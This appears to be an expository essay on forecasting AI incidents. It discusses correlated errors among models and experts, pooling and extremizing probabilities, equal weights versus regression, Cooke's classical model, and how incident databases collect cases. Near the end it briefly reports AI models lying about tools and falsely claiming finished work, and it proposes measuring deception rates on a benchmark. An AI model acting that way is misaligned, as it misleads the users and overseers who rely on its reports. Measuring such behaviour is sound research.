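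Asking one model repeatedly usually adds less information than asking different models. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to questions that call for rough numerical estimates. Thirty answers from the same model were equivalent to 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models would have been equivalent to about 1.65. Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced its error by a median of 1.7 percent. If the answers to each question had been centred on the true value, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent.

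Repeated answers to the same question were independent, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. But they were scattered around the wrong value, and averaging removes only the scatter. The correlation appears across questions because a model that answers a question far too high once tends to do so every time. A forecaster who asks a model thirty times about the same new AI system has the same problem and may mistake a stable answer for an accurate one.

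Repetition helps more when a single answer is very noisy. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that averaging ten forecasts from its system clearly beat using one at random on 1,610 questions. Other kinds of models share errors too. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), a combination of COVID-19 forecasting models had 34 percent less error than a simple baseline. If the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated, the reduction would have been 97 percent.

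Error correlations are harder to interpret when forecasts are probabilities. For *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini about 568 events whose outcomes were known. Their errors correlated at 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier work on people. By the formula, three such models are worth 1.2 independent ones. However, Spiro defined an error as the stated probability minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. By this definition, two forecasters who say 50 percent before every toss of a fair coin have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither has made a mistake. The 0.77 therefore combines shared misjudgement with chance that nobody could have foreseen.

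### Counting one fact three times

Overlapping evidence can also make a probability far too high. Suppose that 2 percent of comparable systems cause a serious incident within a year. A forecaster has three warnings about a new system: a critical news story, an expert's concern and a high-risk rating from a language model. Each kind of warning is three times as common among systems that later cause an incident as among those that don't.

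Bayes' rule is easiest to apply with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The prior of 2 percent is 2:98, or 1:49. If the warnings are independent, each multiplies the odds by 3:

1:49 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27:49, or about 36 percent

But perhaps the expert read the news story, and the story was also in the language model's search results. The forecaster then has one fact seen three times:

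1:49 × 3 = 3:49, or about 6 percent

Most real cases fall in between. The correct multiplier for the second warning is how much it changes the odds for someone who already knows about the first. If the expert did some checking of their own, the multipliers might be 3, 1.5 and 1.2, giving a probability of about 10 percent.

Bayes' rule requires the warnings to be independent among the systems that cause incidents, and also among those that don't. Good warnings will still correlate somewhat across all systems because they respond to the same outcome. This harmless correlation is tiny for rare events. Suppose each warning appears for 60 percent of the systems that will cause an incident and for 20 percent of the rest. If the warnings have nothing else in common, any two of them correlate at about 0.02 across all systems. A correlation of 0.5 would have to come almost entirely from something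 else, such as a shared source or a shared risk factor, and multiplying the odds by 3 for each warning would then count the same evidence repeatedly.

### Pooling probabilities

When several people or models each give a probability, the forecaster combines finished forecasts rather than pieces of evidence. The simplest rule is to take the mean. Taking the median instead ignores how far the extreme forecasts are from the middle. A third rule averages the *log odds*, the logarithms of the odds, and converts the result back to a probability. The choice matters most for rare events. If three experts put the chance of a serious incident at 1, 2 and 30 percent, the mean is 11 percent, the median is 2 percent and the averaged log odds give 4.3 percent.

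Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, illustrates the appeal of log odds with the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither saw it. Each gives the bed they checked a probability of 0.04 percent and splits the rest evenly between the other two. The mean gives the third bed only 50 percent. Averaging the logarithms gives it about 95 percent, because this rule gives heavy weight to an expert's near-certain "no". As a result, one overconfident expert who says 0.0001 percent can pull the pooled probability far down. The rule can't handle a forecast of exactly zero.

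For any set of forecasts, the squared error of the mean forecast equals the average squared error of the forecasts minus their average squared distance from the mean. If two experts give an event probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 and it doesn't happen, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05. Both forecasts are 0.1 from their mean of 0.2, so their average squared distance from it is 0.01. The squared error of the mean is therefore 0.05 − 0.01, or 0.04.

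Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, used this identity to explain why the best forecaster is not always the most useful addition to a pool. They combined forecasts from five AI models on 113 questions. Grok 4 was third best by itself, but its forecasts differed from the other models' forecasts. Dropping it from the best team of five forecasts lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always saying 50 percent earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Dropping GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because each could largely replace the other. The team was chosen and scored on the same questions, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

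Spread is valuable only if it doesn't come with larger errors. A forecaster who picks numbers at random would increase the spread and make the pool worse. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) therefore defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors, not just differences between estimates.

### Why the right pool can be outside the range of forecasts

Neyman gives another example in which all three pooling rules can fail. A coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and two experts are forecasting tomorrow's flip. Each has seen one flip land heads. After *h* heads in *k* flips of such a coin, the probability of heads on the next flip is (*h* + 1)/(*k* + 2), so both experts say 2/3.

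If they saw the same flip, the group has seen one head and the correct pooled probability is 2/3. If they saw different flips, the group has seen two heads in two flips and the correct pooled probability is 3/4. Taking the mean or median of their probabilities, or averaging their log odds, gives 2/3 in both cases.

*Extremizing* corrects for this by moving the pooled forecast away from the prior, which is 1/2 here. In log odds, the rule is:

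extremized forecast = prior + *d* × (average forecast − prior)

With *d* = 1, this is the plain average of the log odds. With *d* equal to the number of experts, it adds up all their evidence, which is correct if the evidence is independent given the outcome. Even the two different flips don't meet that condition, because both depend on the coin's unknown bias. Each expert's evidence doubles the odds on its own, so adding it all would give odds that are too high, 4:1 (a probability of 4/5). After one head, a second is less informative and multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which gives 3:1. The correct *d* is therefore about 1.6.

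*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) gives a coin example in which full addition is correct. The coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and each expert forecasts the probability that it is two-headed. As before, an expert who sees one head forecasts 2/3, but if two experts see heads on different flips, the correct pool is 4/5. Two forecasts of 2/3 can therefore justify a pool of 2/3, 3/4 or 4/5, depending on facts that the forecasts don't contain.

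Extremizing also requires a prior, because it should move the average forecast further from the prior. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, show that pushing a forecast towards the nearer of 0 and 1, as people sometimes describe extremizing, can move it the wrong way. If it rains on 20 percent of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30 percent, the forecasters have seen signs of rain, so the pooled forecast should be above 30 percent.

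This is a serious problem when there is no track record. Neyman reports that a *d* of about 2 has worked well on real forecasts. For the three experts who said 1, 2 and 30 percent, averaging the log odds gives 4.3 percent. A *d* of 2 changes that to 8.9 percent if the prior is 2 percent, but to 1.8 percent if the prior is 10 percent. A forecaster who can't say which prior is right doesn't know whether to move the pooled forecast up or down, and would do better to leave it unchanged.

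### How much to extremize

Averaging is the natural remedy if forecasters differ because of measurement error, with everyone trying to estimate the same true probability and missing by a random amount. In the *partial-information framework* of Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, every forecaster is instead calibrated and makes the best use of some part of the available information, and forecasts differ because the parts differ. Satopää and Ungar prove that any weighted average of calibrated forecasts that differ is itself uncalibrated and too close to the base rate.

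Satopää and colleagues illustrate the framework with a pool of many small pieces of evidence, some for the event and some against. The event happens if the total is positive, and each forecaster sees the sum of some of the pieces. In the simplest version, all *n* forecasters use the same amount of information, and any two share a proportion *λ* of what they use. The right amount of extremizing grows with *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*λ*). This is the formula for the effective number, except that *λ* measures shared information instead of correlated error.

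Suppose two forecasters each use 30 percent of the information and both say 70 percent. In this model, the best combined forecast is 70 percent if they used exactly the same information, about 77 percent if they shared half of it, and about 92 percent if they shared none. Forecasts from people who work closely together should therefore be averaged, while forecasts from people who investigated separate sources justify a combined forecast further from 50 percent than their average.

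The model sets the prior at 50 percent, which is far too high for most serious AI harms, although the model could be adapted. Its assumption that forecasters are calibrated is harder to replace and can only be tested against outcomes. If forecasters are overconfident, averaging pulls their forecasts back towards the base rate and may correct some of the error, while extremizing makes the error worse.

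### Rules for unknown overlap

One can't tell from forecasts how much information the forecasters share, so one can look for a pooling rule that performs tolerably whatever the overlap. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, study this problem for estimates of a quantity, which could be an incident rate. They compare each rule with an ideal forecaster who knows everything the experts know and how to combine it. The ideal forecaster has a lower expected squared error than the prior, and a rule's score is the share of that reduction it is guaranteed to achieve.

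Without further assumptions, no rule for combining forecasts guarantees an accurate result. For example, a failure might occur when exactly one of two switches is on, where each switch is independently equally likely to be on or off. If one expert sees only the first switch and another sees only the second, both will forecast a 50 percent chance of failure. Together they have enough information to know whether the failure will occur, but no rule can recover that answer from their forecasts alone.

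Neyman and Roughgarden exclude such cases by assuming diminishing returns. Roughly, an expert's information must be worth less to someone who already has other experts' information. The guaranteed shares are then:

| Experts | Pick one at random | Average them | Average, then extremize from a known prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 76% |
| 3 | 33% | 52% | 60% |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 41% |
| 7 | 14% | 25% | 31% |

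The shares fall as experts are added because the ideal forecaster has more information, so this is not a reason to consult fewer people. The table supports plain averaging when the prior is unknown. With five experts, averaging guarantees 34 percent, and no rule that does not use the prior can guarantee more than 36 percent. When the prior is known, moderate extremizing is worthwhile, by a factor that approaches √3 (about 1.7) as the number of experts grows.

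These guarantees hold even when the overlap between experts' evidence is unknown, but only if each expert draws the correct conclusion from what they know. They don't protect against experts all misreading the same evidence.

### What agreement can show without outcomes

The same level of agreement between judges is compatible with very different amounts of knowledge. Suppose ten experts rate a group of AI systems, and any two experts' ratings correlate at 0.5. If half the variance in each expert's ratings reflects true risk and the rest is that expert's own independent error, the ten experts count as ten independent sources, and their average rating correlates with true risk at 0.95. If the shared half is instead a common prejudice about developers that has nothing to do with risk, that correlation is zero. The ratings would look alike in both cases, so no statistical analysis of them alone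 could distinguish the two.

Disagreement is more informative, at least about quantities that have a single true value. By the identity for squared errors, the experts' average squared error can't be smaller than the variance of their estimates. If five experts expect 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 incidents next year from the same system, the variance is 8, so their root-mean-square error must be at least √8, or about 2.8 incidents. The variance doesn't limit how large the error can be. If the true expected number is 40, all five experts are badly wrong, even though they disagree only modestly.

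Researchers can test some sources of correlation by changing how they collect judgements. Requesting each rating separately reduced the halo effect in Sunkavalli's study, and giving experts different documents would show how much of their agreement depended on shared reading. Asking the same judge again measures only consistency. Nine of Sunkavalli's 12 models gave reproducible scores after a single request, but their scores correlated with human ones at only about 0.5. The models' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it, on a scale of 1,000.

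Discussion between judges makes their agreement even harder to interpret. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that three rounds of debate between copies of a model shrank the spread of their answers by 93 percent but left their shared error almost unchanged. Copies that revised their answers alone improved at least as much as those that debated. Forecasters should therefore record their estimates before any discussion, because the spread afterwards is a poor guide to how uncertain the group should be.

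Statistical methods can estimate each judge's reliability from patterns of agreement. The best known, by Dawid and Skene, assumes that, given the true answer, judges err independently. When judges share errors, the method can treat a shared error as the correct answer and underestimate the reliability of a judge who was right. On Kohli's main dataset, it was right 70.7 percent of the time, compared with 72.0 percent for a majority vote. On another, it was right 89.5 percent of the time, compared with 88.7 percent for the vote.

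A forecaster can also measure error correlations on similar questions whose answers are known. This may not need many questions, since Kohli's estimate of the effective number stabilised after about 200 items. But the result may not carry over to questions about AI incidents, because correlations can differ between datasets. *RoPoLL* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.49 among 13 language-model judges on two datasets with human reference judgements, and 0.71 on a third whose reference labels came from GPT-4. By the formula, the limit on the effective number would be about 2.0 for the first two datasets and 1.4 for the third.

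The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Neyman traces to Prelec in 2004, rewards experts without waiting for the outcome. Experts give their view and predict what the others will say. They earn more for accurate predictions and for views that are more common than the group expected. Under Prelec's assumptions, an expert who expects the others to be honest does best by being honest too. This may help when experts have reasons to distort their answers, such as a commercial interest in a low estimate, but a group that sincerely shares a mistaken view will still report it.

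## Tests of equal weighting in fields where the outcome became known

Researchers can compute validity only once outcomes are known. In three fields, known outcomes have let them compare equal weights with the alternatives. Psychologists had students' grades and patients' diagnoses, political scientists had election results, and risk analysts had the correct answers to questions they had put to experts.

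### Dawes's five comparisons

The best-known evidence is a table in which Dawes compared equal weights with human judges and regression. In the first study, 861 psychiatric patients took a personality test with 11 scores, and 29 clinical psychologists used the scores to predict whether each patient would later be diagnosed with neurosis or psychosis. In the next two studies, judges predicted the first-year grades of 90 psychology students at the University of Illinois from ten measures of each student, such as test scores, college grades and ratings by peers. The judges were 80 graduate students at Illinois and 41 at Oregon.

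The fourth study was the admissions example, which used three indicators and later faculty ratings for 111 Oregon students. The fifth used an artificial task in which experimenters gave each ellipse a value by a formula, and people estimated that value from the ellipse's size, shape and shade of grey.

| Target outcome | Judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Regression, same cases |
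|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

All the figures are validities, and the first three columns are averages. If scores and grades are roughly normally distributed, a validity of 0.33 means that, of two students, the one a judge rates higher gets the better grades about 61 percent of the time. With a validity of 0.60, this happens about 70 percent of the time.

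Equal weights beat the average judge in every row. Only 5 of the 29 psychologists did better than equal weights, and none of the judges of student grades did. The comparison is weakest for the faculty ratings, where the judges' 0.19 is based on only 23 students because the admissions committee had changed its rating scale.

Regression is most fairly judged on new cases, because its weights were chosen to fit the original ones. On new cases in the psychiatric study, regression scored 0.46 and equal weights scored 0.34. That study had 78 patients per indicator, far more than the 15 or 20 that Dawes thought necessary. On student grades, with nine students per indicator, regression scored 0.03 lower than equal weights, but a gap that small among 90 students could easily be chance. The two rows on grades describe the same 90 students, so they count as only one comparison between equal weights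 and regression.

The "model of the judge" is a regression that predicts a judge's own ratings from the indicators and is then used in place of the judge. These models did better than the judges whose ratings they were fitted to. Their advantage seems to come mainly from consistency rather than from the judges' weights, since random weights with the right signs did about as well or better in four of the five rows. A forecaster who fitted a formula to experts' overall risk ratings of AI systems might therefore get steadier ratings without learning much about the correct weights.

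The ellipses show that adding can work well even when the true rule multiplies. The experimenters' formula was *ij* + *jk* + *ik*, where *i*, *j* and *k* are the values of the three features. If each feature is equally likely to take any value from 1 to 5, independently of the others, the plain sum *i* + *j* + *k* correlates with this formula at 0.97. Increasing any feature increases the formula's value, whatever the values of the others, and the sum captures most of that effect.

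A single strong indicator can be even better. In a study of 60 firms, half of which went bankrupt within three years, 43 bank loan officers classified an average of 74 percent of the firms correctly as bankrupt or not. Using the ratio of assets to liabilities alone gave the correct classification for 80 percent, and only nine officers were more accurate.

Some validities are too high because the outcome measure isn't independent of the indicators. Dawes describes a score for couples, the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of arguing, which correlated at 0.40 with their happiness in one study and at 0.81 in another. In the second study, the couples rated their happiness after recording their own behaviour, and Dawes suspected that the records had influenced the ratings. With AI systems, the outcomes could influence the indicators instead, if experts rate the systems after reading about the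 systems' failures.

### Two cases that test something else

The Hodgkin's disease study supports using experts to code facts, but it did not test equal weights. The doctors' overall severity ratings for 193 patients, all of whom later died, were practically uncorrelated with survival time, and some of the correlations were in the wrong direction. The doctors' codings of the biopsies did predict survival time, but the regression that combined them used weights fitted to those survival times.

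In Denver, Hammond and Adelman used equal weights but had no outcome data. The success Dawes reports is that the city council and the other parties accepted their bullet, which the experts also rated as less likely to cause injury than the police chief's hollow-point. Testing the score's validity would have required records of what happened when officers fired the new bullets.

### Election forecasts

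Election forecasters have few past cases and many plausible indicators, so their problem is closer to AI forecasting than predicting student grades is. They usually predict the governing party's vote share with a regression on a few variables, such as economic growth and the government's popularity. *Improving forecasts using equally weighted predictors* (Graefe, 2015) replaced the weights in nine published models of US presidential elections with equal ones. Across ten elections from 1976 to 2012, the error fell for six of the nine models, and by 5 percent on average.

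In *Do econometric models provide more accurate forecasts when they are more conservative?* (2015), Graefe, Green and Armstrong repeated the test with 18 election-forecasting models from nine countries. The typical model had three variables and used data from 16 past elections, about five per variable. Equal weights reduced the error of 15 models, and the median reduction was 10 percent, but they increased the error of the Portuguese model by 82 percent.

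Adding variables helped more than changing the weights. Graefe put all 27 variables from the nine US models into one equal-weight composite, which missed the vote share by 1.3 percentage points on average. That was 48 percent less than the typical model's error and 29 percent less than the best model's. No regression could estimate 27 separate weights from so few elections. In the later study, averaging the forecasts of eight US models cut the typical error by 36 percent, compared with 43 percent for a composite of their variables. The gains were much smaller in Australia, at 14 and 10 percent, where there were only two models, which shared several variables.

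These composites still relied on known outcomes. In the later study, the researchers reversed some variables so that all correlated positively with the vote, and used the results of the other elections to convert each total into a vote share. The variables also came from models that political scientists had already fitted to past elections. A forecaster of a new kind of AI incident has no past outcomes to use in these ways.

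Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Conditions Under Which Index Models Are Useful*, recommend equal-weight composites when many variables matter, past cases are few and experts know each variable's direction. They recommend taking the directions from experiments where possible, using a structured survey of experts where there is no earlier research, and omitting any variable on which the evidence conflicts. They advise against adding up indicators when one matters more than all the others together, since the forecaster can then rely on that one. They also recommend combining the composite's forecast with those from other methods.

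Graefe and Armstrong were answering critics of their earlier composite, which predicted elections from candidates' biographies, including whether they wore glasses or had written a book. Cote (2011), in *Predicting elections from biographical information about candidates*, complained that they had not adequately explained how they chose the variables or when the method was appropriate. Another critic, Kevin Voss, doubted that many of the variables had any causal effect and pointed out that candidates could change some of them on purpose. Graefe and Armstrong replied that a variable loses its influence once every candidate scores equally on it. This reply is less reassuring for AI, because if only some developers write impressive safety documents to improve their ratings, the composite will rank their systems too favourably until the others catch up.

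### Why simple averages are hard to beat

Economists have found much the same thing when they combine forecasts instead of indicators. The plain average often predicts new cases better than an average that gives more weight to the sources with the best records, even though in theory those sources should get more weight. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, and the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces it through decades of economic data and forecasting competitions.

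According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), the most popular explanation for why equal weights often beat estimated ones is error in estimating the weights. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which give a combined error variance of 0.6. Equal weights give 0.625, about 4 percent more. If the forecaster estimates the first weight from past errors and misses 0.6 by more than 0.1, the error variance is higher than with equal weights. With normally distributed errors, estimated weights need about 23 past forecasts from each source to match equal weights on average.

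Elliott (2011) emphasised that this explanation holds only if the possible gain from optimal weights is small. If the second variance in the example were 4 instead of 1.5, equal weights would raise the error variance by 56 percent over optimal weights, and a few past forecasts would be enough to estimate better weights. Equal weights are therefore safest when the sources are about equally good, or when nobody can tell which are better.

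Some of the reported ties between simple and sophisticated methods may be due to tests that were too weak to detect a difference, rather than to badly estimated weights. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that uncertainty in the underlying models can obscure the effect of the weights, so that a test can't distinguish two combinations unless their weights are surprisingly different.

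Equal weights sometimes do worse than other weightings. In *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025), they performed worse than most other combinations, both in simulations and on real weather data. In a forecasting competition with 100,000 data series, the second-place method used features of each series to choose weights for nine models, but few fields have that many outcomes to learn from. Even a modern neural network may gain little over equal weights. The one in *The Simulacrum* (2026) learned to combine two kinds of forecast and beat their plain average in only about 49 to 59 percent of cases, depending on the dataset.

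### Equal weights as extreme shrinkage

Statisticians explain these results in a way that gives equal weighting less credit. Ordinary regression fits chance patterns in small samples too closely, and *shrinkage* reduces this problem by pulling the weights towards values chosen in advance. Equal weighting is the extreme case, in which the data have no effect on the weights. The blog post *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression"* objects that such a method ignores the data, and argues that a forecaster who gets more data should move to more complex models.

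Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, made the connection exact. They started from ridge regression, which chooses weights to minimise

sum of squared errors + *θ* × sum of squared weights

In their version, the forecaster fixes the direction of every indicator beforehand. As *θ* grows, the expected weights all shrink towards zero, but their ratios approach 1. Only the ratios determine which of two cases ranks higher, so the limit is equal weighting.

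They then tested the range from regression to equal weights on 20 datasets that psychologists had used to show the strength of simple rules. Intermediate amounts of shrinkage beat equal weights on all 20, at every sample size they tried. Ordinary regression also beat equal weights when it was given the indicators' directions. When both methods had to learn the directions from the data, equal weights could still win.

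This affects how to interpret older comparisons of equal weights and regression. In one that Graefe and Armstrong cite, equal weights were right on 69 percent of new cases and regression on 68 percent. Part of the apparent benefit of equal weights may have come from knowing the direction of each predictor's effect, or from learning it in a simpler way.

Shrinking weights towards equality is also safer than shrinking them towards zero. In *Robust priors for regularized regression*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2020) used a penalty that pulls all the weights towards one common size. With 50 training pairs from each of 20 datasets, this method predicted well however strong the penalty was, whereas ordinary ridge regression, which pulls weights towards zero, predicted worse when the penalty was strong. Pulling the weights towards a scrambled set of regression weights did not prevent this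 decline.

Graefe and colleagues got a similar result in the election study. Shrinking the weights towards zero reduced the median error by at most 3 percent. Moving them 70 to 90 percent of the way towards equality reduced it by 11 percent, slightly more than making them fully equal did.

Without outcomes, a forecaster has no data to justify moving the weights away from equal, so the criticism applies only once outcomes arrive. The blog post suggests using the first few outcomes to test a simple rule and fitting weights only when there are more. For instance, ten AI systems with known incident rates can give a rough idea of whether the composite has any validity, but not if the forecaster also uses them to choose the weights.

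### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Some experts may deserve more trust than others, which raises a similar question about weighting them equally. In the *classical model*, which Roger Cooke and colleagues developed in the 1980s, experts answer test questions along with the questions of real interest. They give a low, a middle and a high value for each quantity, with a 5 percent chance that the truth is below the low value and a 5 percent chance that it is above the high one. One test question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016, and the answer was 200.

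Each expert receives two scores. *Statistical accuracy* is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. On ten questions, a well-calibrated expert has a 7 percent chance of having three or more true values fall outside the stated ranges, and about a 9 in a million chance of having seven or more do so. The *information* score is higher for narrower ranges, to discourage experts from giving ranges too wide to be useful. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and in the standard version it drops to zero if statistical accuracy is below a threshold.

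The resulting weights can be very unequal. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine people answered 14 test questions, and two surgical residents received 93 percent of the weight. Across a set of hypothetical patients, the estimated risks of death within 30 days ranged from 20.7 to 62.7 percent with equal weights and from 11.9 to 50.8 percent with the unequal ones.

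Luck on a few questions is unlikely to explain such differences between experts. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, randomly swapped answers among the members of each panel. If only luck separated the experts, their scores should have been about as far apart after the swapping as before, but the scores in the real panels were much further apart. Most experts also gave poor ranges. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of individuals in 33 studies were statistically accurate.

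### The dispute over Cooke's weights

Early tests favoured Cooke's method partly because of how they were designed. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the combined forecasts were evaluated on the same questions, and with the same product of scores, used to set the weights. When Robert Clemen removed one question at a time and predicted it using weights based on the rest, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng extended this check to 40 studies and also found that Cooke's weights performed worse on questions left out of the weighting.

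Later researchers held back more questions at once. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights using 80 percent of each study's test questions, scored them on the rest, and averaged the results over all such splits. Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, compared with 32 of 33 when the same questions were used to set and score the weights. Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts, and Cooke's weights did better in 42.

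This answers the objection about reusing questions, but the winner still depends on the product of the two scores. Equal weights had better statistical accuracy on the held-back questions, averaging 0.54 against 0.43. (A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5.) Cooke's weights won because they gave much narrower ranges. Narrow ranges help an engineer choose between designs, but someone estimating a severe AI harm may prefer wider ones, since false confidence could have very serious consequences.

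Cooke and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the middle estimates, which the method does not directly reward. The simplest approach, averaging the experts' middle values, missed by 1.65 times as much as Cooke's weighting and 1.46 times as much as an equal-weight average of the experts' full probability distributions. In the beef example, averaging 48 middle values gave 533, while both averages of distributions had middle values close to the true 200. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and averaging their full distributions. The equal-weight average of distributions missed by about 13 percent more than Cooke's weighting, apparently on the same questions that had determined the weights.

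The same trade-offs appear when the experts are language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found that equal averaging was competitive when every model was strong but fragile when the panel included unreliable ones. Cooke's weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness. This suggests that even a forecaster who distrusts fine differences in weight could use test questions to identify judges who should get no weight.

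### What test questions could be for AI

*World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* explains that a good test question has an answer that nobody knows when the experts respond but that becomes known later. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) also prefers questions about the future to questions about the past. Using questions about the future matters even more for language models, which may have seen past answers in their training data.

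Evaluation outcomes are the easiest source of test questions. Before a test run, experts could state ranges for a new model's deception rate on a fixed version of SWE-DeceptionBench, separately for each stage of the software project. The answers would be available as soon as the run ended. Counts from real use would be closer to incidents. OpenAI's 20 tracked behaviours could have supplied 20 questions, more than the 7 to 17 used in the studies that Colson and Cooke analysed, but outside experts would depend on the company to publish the results. For self-driving cars in California, experts could predict the number of collisions each company will report in the next quarter. Predicting new entries in the AI Incident Database would be a poorer test, because it would partly reward knowledge of what journalists cover.

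Questions about one model may not be independent. An expert who underestimates a new model's general ability will probably be wrong about most of its test scores, so ten such questions could contain little more information than two or three. Cooke's usual accuracy score treats all ten as independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this dependence. Asking about several models from different developers should also reduce it.

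Finding relevant test questions is harder. Someone who predicts test scores well may know little about how criminals will use a model or how hospitals will supervise it. For a catastrophe that has never happened, every available test question comes from a related subject. Cooke's own studies share this weakness to some extent. As Colson and Cooke acknowledge, analysts seldom get to observe the quantities they wanted to know, so nearly all the evidence for the method comes from the test questions. The procedure is also fairly demanding, as Hanea and Nane note in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. Equal weights are a reasonable default when the panel is small and the only test questions are loosely related to the forecast.

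### What carries over to AI

The case against fitted weights applies well to AI forecasting, because errors in estimating weights depend on the number of outcomes and not on the subject. A forecaster with five indicators and results from three earlier models has less than one case per indicator, while even the student studies had nine.

The case for equal weights applies less well to AI, since it requires knowing whether each indicator raises or lowers the predicted outcome, which admissions committees had learned from experience. Even an indicator as simple as how recent a model is can mislead. The assumption that newer models deceive less would have been wrong for lying about tools, which became three times as common from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. The same indicator would have been nearly irrelevant for predicting false claims of finished work.

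The targets in these studies were also fairly stable. Dawes tested regression weights on new students from the same department and the same few years. AI forecasters usually have to make predictions about a new generation of models, often with new tools and new users. The election studies come closest to this because they cover decades of political change, but Graefe and colleagues tested each election with weights and scales estimated from all the other elections, including later ones.

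Most of this evidence concerns ranking. Critics told Dawes that correlation was the wrong measure because it ignores that some mistakes do more harm than others. He replied that most social choices are comparative, as when a graduate school picks the best applicants for a fixed number of places. An AI company deciding which systems to audit first also needs only a ranking, and even a validity of 0.4 would help. A ranking is not enough for a regulator who needs an incident rate, since multiplying every system's rate by ten would leave the composite's validity unchanged.

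## From a score to a rate: incident records and zero counts

To turn a ranking into probabilities, a forecaster has to add two numbers. One is the base rate, taken here as the probability of an incident for a system with an average score. The other is the *slope*, the factor by which the odds of an incident grow with each standard deviation of the score:

odds of an incident = base-rate odds × slope^(score in standard deviations)

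Suppose the base rate is 1 percent a year, so the odds are 1:99. If each standard deviation doubles the odds, a system two standard deviations above average has odds of 4:99, or a probability of about 4 percent. If each standard deviation quadruples the odds, the system has odds of 16:99, or a probability of about 14 percent. Its place in the ranking is the same in both cases. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates.

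| Base rate | Slope of 1 (score is useless) | Slope of 2 | Slope of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 14% |
| 5% | 5% | 17% | 46% |

Records usually give the rate for a whole group, which is higher than its average member's rate because the riskiest systems raise it. If scores follow a normal distribution and 1 percent of the group have incidents, the estimate for the system above falls from 4 percent to about 3 percent, or from 14 percent to about 6 percent.

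A forecaster needs outcome data to estimate the slope. Distinguishing a slope of 2 from a slope of 4 with reasonable confidence takes roughly eight incidents, which at a base rate of 1 percent means following about 800 systems for a year. Validity can also mislead, because a correlation with a rare yes-or-no outcome is always small. At that base rate, a slope of 4 corresponds to a validity of only about 0.13. Until there are enough incidents, the forecaster can only guess at the slope and show how the forecast changes with it. Two public databases already list thousands of AI incidents, which makes the base rate look easier to find.

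### How cases enter the databases

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers. Mengesha and colleagues report that it had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in articles that they happen to come across. Human editors decide whether each submission fits the database's definition, and they group reports of the same event together, which left 1,460 incidents.

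The editors' searches also affect the count. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 109 records added between February and April 2026. Many concern older events because Atherton had been searching Balkan news and fact-checking sites for missed cases. One is a 2023 video that apparently used AI to imitate the footballer Luka Modrić. A plot of new records by month would show a burst of deepfake scams in early 2026, partly because of these searches.

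*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, automatically records AI incidents from the news. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, where AI led to harm; hazards, where it plausibly could; and unrelated news. Another model looks for duplicates. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage, such as a report on a lawsuit, is likely to appear as a separate event.

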